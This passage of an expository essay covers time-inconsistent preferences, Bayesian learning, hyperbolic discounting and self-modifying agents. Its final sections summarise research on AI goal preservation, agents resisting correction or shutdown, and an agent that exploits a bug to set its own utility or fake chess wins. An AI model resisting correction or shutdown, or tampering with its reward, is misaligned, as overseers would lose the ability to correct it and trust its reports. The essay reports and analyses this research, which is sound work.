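| Probability of the report | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability that the teacher is good, given the report | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Value of lessons | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Value of the beach | 6 | 6 |

The second row comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of both a good teacher and a given report by the probability of that report. For an unfavourable report this is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. Her best plan is to take lessons after a favourable report and go to the beach after an unfavourable one. It is worth 7.88, compared with 7 for taking lessons whatever she hears.

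In May she will still want to follow this plan. In January, the unfavourable branch adds 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 to the value of her plan if she would take lessons there, and 0.38 × 6 = 2.28 if she would go to the beach. If the report is unfavourable, she divides both numbers by 0.38 and gets about 3.7 and 6. The beach is still better, because dividing both values by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. The favourable branch no longer matters, because it contributed a separate term to the sum. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes by a common positive factor, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires the same of discount weights.

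*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends time inconsistency to plans of this kind. An agent is inconsistent if it makes an observation it had planned for and then does not act as planned. By this definition, going to the beach in June is part of the woman's plan.

The argument fails for agents that do not evaluate a plan by adding up the values of its branches. Many models of investment assume that an investor likes a high average return (the mean) and dislikes spread around it (the variance). Suppose an investor values a prospect at its mean minus a twentieth of its variance. She will receive 20 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she must choose between 6 for certain and a second toss for 20 or nothing.

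Before the first toss, the plan to gamble gives her a three-quarters chance of 20. It has a mean of 15 and a variance of 75, and she values it at 11.25. The plan to take the 6 has a mean of 13 and a variance of 49, and she values it at 10.55, so she plans to gamble. But once the coin lands tails, the gamble has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100 and is worth only 5 to her, so she takes the 6.

She has learned only that the coin fell tails, which her plan allowed for. The gamble looked good beforehand partly because it raised the average result after tails from 6 to 10, closer to the 20 she would get after heads. Once the coin has fallen tails, she can no longer get the 20, so narrowing the gap has no value. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, trace the inconsistency to variance not being linear in the probabilities. They find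 the same inconsistency in cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice in which people distort probabilities. A gambler who chooses this way may plan to leave the casino if she loses and play on if she wins, and then do the opposite.

Hu and Zhou also describe how a naive agent could become sophisticated. She observes what she actually does, plans again assuming her later selves will behave that way, and repeats. In a problem with T periods, she needs at most T − 1 rounds, because each round corrects at least one more step, working back from the end.

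Some rules other than expected utility also keep an agent's plans consistent over time. In the recursive models that David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced, an agent evaluates a plan using the evaluations it will make at the next date, so its current and later evaluations cannot conflict. But such an agent may care when it learns the outcome of a risk, even if it can do nothing with the information. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite a calculation that, with the usual parameters, people in one such model would give up about 30 per cent of their lifetime consumption to learn everything early. They study an alternative in which the agent does not care about this timing but is generally time inconsistent. In most of their investment examples, the inconsistency reduces the agent's welfare only slightly,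 by about 1 per cent in one case and 4 per cent in another.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

In January the woman doesn't know what she will believe in May, but she knows what she will believe on average: 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 comes to 0.7, her present probability. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can expect to change her mind, but not to change it in a particular direction. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a requirement of rationality out of this, the reflection principle:

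P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

On the supposition that she will later give A the probability x, she should give it the probability x already.

In his argument, the woman thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the teacher is good, but knows she will lower it to 0.5 by May, whatever she hears. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 7 that pays 10 if the teacher is good, then buys it back in May for 5. She considers each price fair at the time, but she is certain to lose 2.

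The principle should still fail when a person expects her beliefs to change for reasons other than learning. David Christensen, in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), imagines a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Expecting to take it gives someone no reason to think now that she will be able to fly. William Talbott pointed out in the same year that forgetting has a similar effect. A man who has just eaten spaghetti is sure of it tonight. He can expect that in a year he will have forgotten this dinner and will guess from how often he eats spaghetti, but that gives him no reason to doubt tonight what he ate.

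The bookmaker's profit doesn't refute these examples, because it shows only that two sets of beliefs disagree. He could make the same profit from a married couple by selling the ticket to the more confident spouse and buying it back from the other, and this would not show that either was irrational. A person should defer to her later self if she expects that self to have all her present evidence and more and to have reasoned well from it.

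If she doesn't expect this, she may have reason to precommit even though her utility function never changes. For example, a woman at a party may know that after four drinks she will be sure she can drive home safely. She wants to get home alive whether she is sober or drunk, but she gives her keys to a friend because she distrusts her later judgement of the risk.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

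Learning can also make a consistent agent look like a hyperbolic discounter. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. At any moment a flock of crows may arrive and eat it all. Even a perfectly patient bird should give a distant meal less weight, because the crows may eat it first. The same applies to an agent that may die before collecting a reward.

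Let λ be the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears or the agent dies. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and the agent discounts exponentially. Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ, and its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k).

1. The probability of survival to t is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs: ∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ, from λ = 0 to infinity. This equals (1/k)/(1/k + t), or 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic weight.
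2. If the agent is still alive at time s, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long at each hazard rate. The result is another exponential distribution, with the smaller mean k/(1 + ks).
3. Putting this new mean in place of k gives the probability of surviving for a further time t: (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)).

At time s the agent therefore gives the date s + t its original weight, 1/(1 + k(s + t)), multiplied by 1 + ks. The multiplier is the same for every later date, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent is time consistent. (When k is 1, these weights are proportional to those that Miller and Yampolskiy's agent gave itself by rewriting its preferences.)

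In the earlier choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, with k = 1 per day, the two rewards are worth 8 and 10 on Monday, as they were for the hyperbolic discounter. But an agent that survives until Tuesday has learned that the world is probably less dangerous than it had expected. Its mean hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 1/2, so it expects to survive another day with probability 2/3. The 30 is now worth 20, which is more than 16, so the agent waits.

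Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used an exponential prior to explain why people in experiments seem to discount hyperbolically. The explanation fits the participants who violated stationarity but kept to their earlier choices. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that the explanation does not rely on a dislike of waiting, since the agent discounts a delayed reward only for the chance that it won't arrive.

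In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) allows for a dislike of waiting as well as for the risk. He proves that an agent that follows Bayes' rule keeps to its plans exactly when its pure time preference is exponential, whatever form the risk takes. Such an agent's impatience diminishes with delay if and only if the hazard rate falls with time. Human mortality could still explain diminishing impatience, even though the risk of death rises with age after childhood. People differ in how frail they are and do not know their own frailty, so each year a person survives is evidence that she is robust. If this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, the hazard rate she expects falls.

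Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model cannot explain why people reverse their plans. In an example they take from O'Donoghue and Rabin, most people asked in February would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they want to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin are right that Sozou's learner would not do this. They also argue that it would become more determined not to postpone, because each day the task doesn't disappear lowers the hazard rate, but this does not follow. In February the learner already judged the fortnight after 1 April by the risk that would remain if the task were still there on 1 April, since otherwise it would have no choice to make. The relative weight of the two dates is therefore the same in February and on 1 April, just as the ratio in the example above was 2/3 on both Monday and Tuesday.

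In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, preferences reverse because the arrival time of a reward is uncertain. Suppose a bird can watch only one of two bushes. Raspberries worth 100 are due to ripen on day 5, and blackberries worth 125 on day 10. Crows come to eat the fruit once in ten days on average. The raspberries have a 40 per cent chance of ripening early and the blackberries an 80 per cent chance, spread evenly over the days before their due dates. At the start, waiting for the raspberries is worth 68 and waiting for the blackberries 72. If neither has ripened by day 4, the values are 91 and 87, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' early value came from the chance that they would ripen soon, and that chance has shrunk. A bird that knew these odds could have planned from the start to switch if neither fruit had ripened by then.

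The formula 1/(1 + kt) alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent will keep to its plans. Tan, Wei and Zhou (2019), in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*, obtain a general form of it by averaging exponential discount functions, as the learner averages over hazard rates. But in their model the average is a fixed taste, which the agent applies afresh at every date. An agent that survives until Tuesday learns something about the dangers around it, but not about how much it dislikes waiting, so the agent in this model has no reason to rescale its weights and becomes inconsistent. They show that for some problems about when to invest, even a sophisticated agent of this kind has no equilibrium plan.

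*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applied Sozou's idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Such programs usually multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, which amounts to assuming a known, constant risk that the task will end. Fedus and colleagues had a program learn the value of each action under many values of γ at once, then combined the results using the fact that the integral of γ^(kt) over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + kt).

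They tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent's risk of dying at each step depends on a hidden hazard rate, drawn afresh each time from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. This advantage depended on knowing the distribution of risks. With k set to half its true value, the hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.814. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the best exponential one.

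The agent in Pathworld chooses only once, so it cannot reverse a plan. In a task with several decisions, an agent that applied 1/(1 + kt) afresh at each step would ignore what it had learned from surviving so far, and would behave like the agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday. Fedus and colleagues also tried the method on Atari video games, where it improved on a strong program of the time in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned with many values of γ and acted on only one did almost as well, so the improvement came from learning with many values, not from choosing hyperbolically.

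### Misjudging one's own future tastes

People have expectations about themselves as well as about the world. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, the weather or a habit. A person who is now in state s′ predicts her utility in a future state s as

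ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′).

If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes that her tastes will stay the same. For values in between, she sees the direction of the change but underestimates its size. Suppose a coat will be worth 80 to a shopper in ordinary winter weather but would be worth 160 if every day were as cold as today. With α = 0.25, she expects it to be worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 160 = 100. She orders it for 90 and regrets it when it arrives on an ordinary day.

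The agent that chose between consumption plans without allowing for the coming wedding made this kind of mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues show that when people form habits, projection bias makes them consume too much early in life and later save less than they had planned. They underestimate how much spending today will raise what they need to feel satisfied tomorrow. This looks like present bias to an observer, but the person may discount exponentially and have an unchanging utility function over habits.

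Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the bias in orders of cold-weather items. Cold weather could lead sensible people to order more coats, so the number of orders is weak evidence of bias. Returns are more informative, because a shopper who correctly predicts how often she will need a coat should be no more likely to return it if she ordered it on a colder day. Conlin and colleagues estimated that the probability of a return was 3.95 per cent higher if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. The effect is small, but it is in the predicted direction and comes from real purchases.

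Buyers of much more expensive goods seem to be affected too. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a study of more than forty million vehicle transactions, found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars depended heavily on the weather on the day of purchase. A later article, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), discusses salience as another possible explanation. Sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to a folding roof without making her overestimate how much she will enjoy it in November. The same could be true of coats in cold weather, so these data are stronger evidence that the weather distorts choices than they are for the formula.

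### When other people expect the plan to change

A planner may abandon its plan even if its preferences never change, it predicts everything correctly and it learns nothing new. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect any houses there. The following figures, invented for illustration, give the value of each outcome to society.

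| | Government builds no dams | Government builds dams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds houses | 0 | −100 |
| People build houses | −70 | −40 |

The houses are worth 60 to their owners, unprotected houses would suffer flood damage of 130, and the dams cost taxpayers 100. If people believe the announcement, they stay away and society gets 0, the best result. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will build the dams, because society gets −40 with them and −70 without them. So people build the houses, and society ends up with −40. The government's ranking of the four outcomes stays the same throughout.

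Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to monetary policy. In a simplified version, a central bank wants to minimise π²/2 − (π − πᵉ), where π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation that the public expected when it agreed wages. The first term is the harm inflation does, and the second reflects the extra jobs that unexpected inflation creates. If the public expects zero inflation, the bank can reduce its loss from 0 to −1/2 by setting π at 1. Since 1 is the bank's best choice whatever the public expects, the public learns to expect 1, and the bank then has a loss of 1/2 and no extra jobs. The bank would do better if a law fixed inflation at zero.

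The argument about the piano lessons does not apply here, because it depends on the assumption that the woman's plans for after an unfavourable report have no effect outside that branch. The government's refusal to build dams is valuable outside the branch where people have built on the plain, because it keeps them from building in the first place. Once they have built, the refusal has lost that value, much as the investor's gamble lost part of its value after tails. The remedy is precommitment, for example a law against building on the plain. How much an agent needs precommitment depends on how well others can predict its actions. Everitt and colleagues note that someone with access to an AI system's source code could predict them especially well.

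### When the picture of the world is replaced

In all these cases the agent could describe in advance everything it might learn. The woman knew that the teacher was either good or bad, and her utility function covered both possibilities. A deeper change of belief can replace the terms the agent uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the agent can no longer apply its utility function, even though the function has not changed.

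De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into those of the old. A function φ gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a program searches for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce as closely as possible the other's predictions about what the agent's actions do and what the agent will see.

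He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search got stuck in different solutions depending on where it started. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

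The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5, although the agent had never valued anything at 0.5. Even the original goal is ambiguous, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell in the old corridor but are different cells in the new one. De Blanc finds the right end the more natural reading but allows that the agent might stop one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought. The old utility function fits both readings equally well, so choosing between them requires other information, such as what the designers wanted.

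Defining utility over what the agent perceives would avoid the problem, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. An agent that valued the signal might learn to manipulate it. He admits that his own method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

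He suggests that designers could give an agent a family of possible models and translate its utility function into each of them before switching it on. A change of model would then be one more branch in the agent's plan, which it could follow as the woman followed hers. This protects the designers' intentions only for models in the family. An agent that arrived at a model outside it would have to choose the translation itself.

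## Whether an artificial agent would preserve its goals

De Blanc's agent kept its utility function and had to work out how to apply it to a new model of the world. An agent that can edit its own program could replace the function. Most theorists who have considered this expect such an agent to keep its function and to resist anyone else who tries to change it. This behaviour is called goal preservation.

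### The argument from present goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it four years later. It has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal, which is something it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It knows that the goal it has tomorrow will determine what it does tomorrow.
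3. If it has a different goal tomorrow, it will do less for the present one.
4. It judges every option, including a change of goal, by the goal it has today.

An agent that judges a change of goal by its current goals expects the change to go badly and has a reason to prevent it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who could alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be perfectly content, but the agent deciding whether to allow the change still loves books and counts every burnt book as a loss.

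The argument for goal preservation doesn't depend on what the goal is, so Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats it as a convergent instrumental goal, one that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. This applies only to final goals, since an agent trying to cure a disease will drop one line of research for a better one. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals may be more basic than survival. If a program designed to make paperclips is deleted, little is lost as long as a copy with the same goal keeps running, but the program's survival does nothing for that goal if it now pursues a different one.

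Recent papers still use this argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies it to a paperclip maximiser, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists goal preservation among the tendencies that capable systems will have unless something counteracts them.

The third premise fails if someone else will make the paperclips anyway, or if the new goal requires the same actions as the old one, because the agent then loses nothing by changing its goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On the simplest account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, so whether keeping a goal promotes it depends on what would happen if the agent gave it up.

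### When a change of goal serves the goal

Omohundro described three situations in which a rational agent would change its own utility function. In all of them, the function matters for some reason besides its effect on the agent's later choices.

An agent may have reason to change its goals if its utility function refers to itself. Suppose an agent's utility is the length of time for which its utility function is zero everywhere. It can get utility only by adopting the zero function, after which it has no reason to do anything. Omohundro thought designers were unlikely to build such an agent, because they care about what a system does rather than how it represents its goals.

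An agent short of memory could also delete the parts of its utility function that cover situations it never expects to meet. This is risky because those situations might arise after all. Omohundro expected most utility functions to be small compared with an agent's other resources, so deleting parts would usually save little.

The third situation involves threats. Suppose a rival can take 10 from the agent, and the agent can retaliate, losing 3 itself and making the rival lose much more. Once the 10 is gone, retaliating would only add to the agent's losses, so it would not retaliate. A rival that knows this takes the 10. But if the agent gives itself a preference for revenge and lets the rival inspect its code, the rival leaves it alone, and the agent is 10 better off by its original utility function. This precommitment works for the same reason as a law against building on the flood plain.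 The rival must believe that the agent runs the code it inspects.

Bostrom gives a similar list and adds that an agent may care about what other people want its goals to be. None of these cases contradicts the fourth premise, because in each one the agent uses its current function to decide to change that function.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. At each step in its model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, the agent chooses its whole policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The paper compares three ways of valuing a plan.

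A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its present function, but predicts that future as if its present policy would stay in force even after it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its modified self will make the future choices.

Suppose a machine sorts parcels today and tomorrow and gives both days equal weight. Its utility for a day is the share of parcels it sorts correctly, which is 0.8 if it works and 0 if it stands idle. Today it can also switch to a utility function that assigns 1 to every day, whatever happens. It would then have no reason to work, so suppose it would stand idle.

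| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its function | Value it expects if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Keeps |

The hedonistic machine also applies the new function to today's work, because in the model the new function is already in place when the machine scores the day. It may therefore sort nothing on either day. The ignorant machine rates the options equally, and if it happens to switch, it will sort parcels today but none tomorrow. Only the realistic machine is sure to do what its designers wanted.

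Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the constant function is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, since the highest possible score is 1 at every step. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to enter a command that sets its utility to 1. After that, the only risk to its score is that someone changes the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about its own survival. They also prove that for an ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent have equal value, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

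If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. A successor policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than the present policy, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, foresees what the successor would do, and scores the result by the original utility function. The agent therefore rejects that successor. The same reasoning applies to whichever successor it does adopt.

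Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition. The three results are useful mainly because they separate two conditions that Omohundro's argument does not distinguish: the agent must foresee how a modification would change its behaviour, and it must judge that behaviour by its current utility function.

The theorem also rests on restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and that nobody else modifies it. It also assumes that the agent's utility depends on what happens in the world, and that neither its utility nor its observations depend on the modifications themselves. These last conditions exclude two of Omohundro's exceptions, a utility function that refers to itself and a rival that reads the agent's code.

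Even then, the realistic agent can make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to make the same choices with less computation. It may also interfere with what it observes. For example, the chess program could keep its original function but alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

### Hibbard's proof and the discount function

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent able to replace its own program at every step would keep it. He assumed that the agent discounts by a constant factor, that its environment can neither read nor write its program, and that it changes programs only for a strict improvement. His proof is by contradiction:

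1. Suppose that at some point the agent's program P strictly prefers to hand over to another program, Q.
2. After at least one possible observation, Q must then do better than P would. This means that Q chooses a better pair, consisting of an action and a program for the step after.
3. But P could have chosen the same pair, and P always chooses the pair with the highest value. Q therefore cannot do better.

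Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Hibbard's rule that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement prevents the accidental self-modifications an ignorant agent might otherwise make. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

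Hibbard concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its discounting, whereas Miller and Yampolskiy's agent had good reason to replace its weights 1/(1+t). Both results are correct. They differ because Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor. He begins with a general discount function, whose weights need only have a finite sum, but for self-modification he replaces it with a constant factor γ to keep the equations simple. With a constant factor, the value the agent gives today to everything from tomorrow onwards is γ times the value it will give it tomorrow, so the best program by tomorrow's standard is also the best by today's, as step 3 requires.

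Other weights that depend only on the delay break this link. Hibbard's paper itself describes a reinforcement-learning agent that counts rewards in full up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the rest. With a horizon of one step, this is the agent that passed up rewards of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 and never collected anything. Suppose it can now rewrite itself, and it foresees that its later self would go on postponing. At step 1 it has three options:

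- Collecting now is worth 1/2.
- Moving on without a change is worth nothing, because its later self will not collect at step 2 and it gives later rewards no weight.
- Moving on after fixing its step-1 weights in place is worth 2/3, because its later self will then collect at step 2.

The rewrite is a strict improvement, so even an agent that follows Hibbard's rule would make it. A naive agent would see no reason to, because it expects its later self to follow the plan anyway.

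Whether an agent would preserve its goals therefore depends on whether its preferences are time-consistent. A constant discount factor makes them consistent, and by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, so does any fixed list of weights for calendar dates. Once the postponing agent has rewritten itself, it has such a list and no reason to change it again. The investor who dislikes variance would also change her later self if she could, so that it kept to her plan to gamble after tails.

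Omohundro's argument and Miller and Yampolskiy's both assume that an agent judges a change to itself by its present preferences. If so, the agent will try to make its later choices agree with how it now ranks outcomes at different dates. It has a reason to change its program if the program would lead to choices that conflict with that ranking, and otherwise it leaves the program alone.

### Agents that make mistakes

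All these proofs concern agents that choose perfectly. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak dropped this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021). They studied four imperfections: an agent may fail to pick the best action, have a slightly wrong goal, have an inaccurate model of the world, or use the wrong discount factor. If a self-modifying agent may fail to pick the best action, its performance can deteriorate exponentially. Self-modification does not make the problems caused by the other three imperfections worse over time.

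Suppose an agent can receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so that a perfect future is worth 10. The agent is willing to accept any option whose value is within 0.1 of the best. It is then offered a modification that would leave it working perfectly for 44 steps and make it useless from then on. Because the loss is 44 steps away, its present value is only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. The agent may therefore accept the modification, since the loss is within its tolerance.

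An equally careless agent that couldn't modify itself would have avoided this loss, because it would choose again at step 45, when the loss would count as 10, far too much to overlook. The modified agent no longer has the judgement to notice the loss, so it loses everything after step 44 because of a 1 per cent error in a single choice.

This is a worst case, since the agent has to come across such a modification and then fail to reject it. But it still shows that the theorem about realistic agents doesn't extend to agents that are only close to realistic. The three milder imperfections have a different effect because an agent with a slightly wrong goal can still be perfect at pursuing that goal. Omohundro's argument implies that it will pass the same wrong goal on to its successors, so the error persists but doesn't grow.

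### Trusting a successor

An agent could avoid careless modifications to itself by requiring proof that each one is beneficial. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program, the Gödel machine, that may rewrite any part of its code under this rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

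The agent can't check each of its successor's choices in advance, especially if the successor is more intelligent. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is good, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. The second step is a problem if the successor uses the same proof system as the agent.

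By Löb's theorem, if a system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T can prove P. If T could prove that all of its own proofs are reliable, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by the theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all of its own proofs are reliable.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. If it reasons with a system T plus an axiom stating that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that also has the new axiom. If it starts with a hundred axioms of this kind, it can approve a chain of a hundred successors, each with one axiom fewer than the last. The goal is preserved, but each successor has a weaker ability to reason. Leaving the program unchanged doesn't help, because the agent would still have to trust the proofs that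 its later self will find with the same system.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave technical ways around the obstacle but described their solution as partial. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

People trust their own future reasoning without proving that it is sound. An artificial agent could likewise rely on evidence instead of proof, but it would have to accept some risk each time it rewrote itself. If each of 100 successive rewrites has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, and errors are independent and never corrected, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. An agent could therefore fail to preserve a goal for centuries, however strongly it wanted to keep that goal at the start.

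### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute Bostrom's argument that artificial agents would tend to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality, because he holds that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take a means required by a goal it has at the time. It may do everything the goal requires while it has the goal, and after dropping it, means-rationality no longer requires the agent to pursue it.

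In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic tests this conclusion with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second, and she knows that the wall will then stay unfinished. She doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

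Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that someone who deliberately deprives herself of a means she will need later, for instance by throwing away her brushes, is normally irrational. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure comes when the goal "is not the agent's goal". The critic replies that an agent is means-irrational if she doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not a failure follows while she still has the goal.

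A variation on the example favours the critic. Suppose the button is broken, so Marian is certain to lose her goal overnight, but today she can hire a painter to finish the wall tomorrow. If her goal is for the wall to be blue, she has a reason to hire him, even though she won't care about the colour by then. People likewise make wills, even though they will have no goals once they are dead. If the colour of the wall tomorrow is a reason to hire a painter today, it is equally a reason to press a working button. Someone could insist that hiring the painter is optional too, but that would imply that Parfit's young nobleman had no reason to sign away his estates.

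In the same discussion, another commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent that maximise the total score of all future outcomes. One scores every outcome by its present function, so it protects its goal. The other scores each outcome by the function it will have at the time, so it would like to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. These are the realistic and hedonistic agents under other names. Southan answers that the paper relies on neither and doesn't predict what an AI will do. He says that keeping a goal is usually rational, but that means-rationality doesn't forbid dropping it. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences of the first kind, perhaps because their makers will build them to resemble people. But Omohundro and Bostrom wanted their arguments to cover every possible superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and an argument based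 on how systems are built does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what an agent has reason to do from what it can coherently do. Southan and colleagues' claim is about coherence. They hold that an agent that drops its goal contradicts nothing it is committed to at the time. Even if coherence does not require an agent to keep its goal, the agent can be expected to keep it if it compares the consequences of keeping and dropping the goal, scores both by its current goal, and acts on the result. Gallow defends a claim of about this strength in *Instrumental Divergence*. Using decision theory, he finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its desires, even if those desires are selected at random.

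The objection does refute the idea that intelligence alone would make an agent guard its goals. Discarding its utility function is an optimal policy for Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, and they note that this holds even if the agent foresees how the change would affect its later actions. The fourth premise describes how an agent evaluates the future, and designers or a training process could produce an agent that evaluates it differently.

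### Goals that people want to correct

A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with their own solution. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if, among other things, it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. A realistic agent will do neither if it expects the result to be worse according to its original utility function.

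A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives conditions under which an agent will try to influence whether it is shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates the theorem for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

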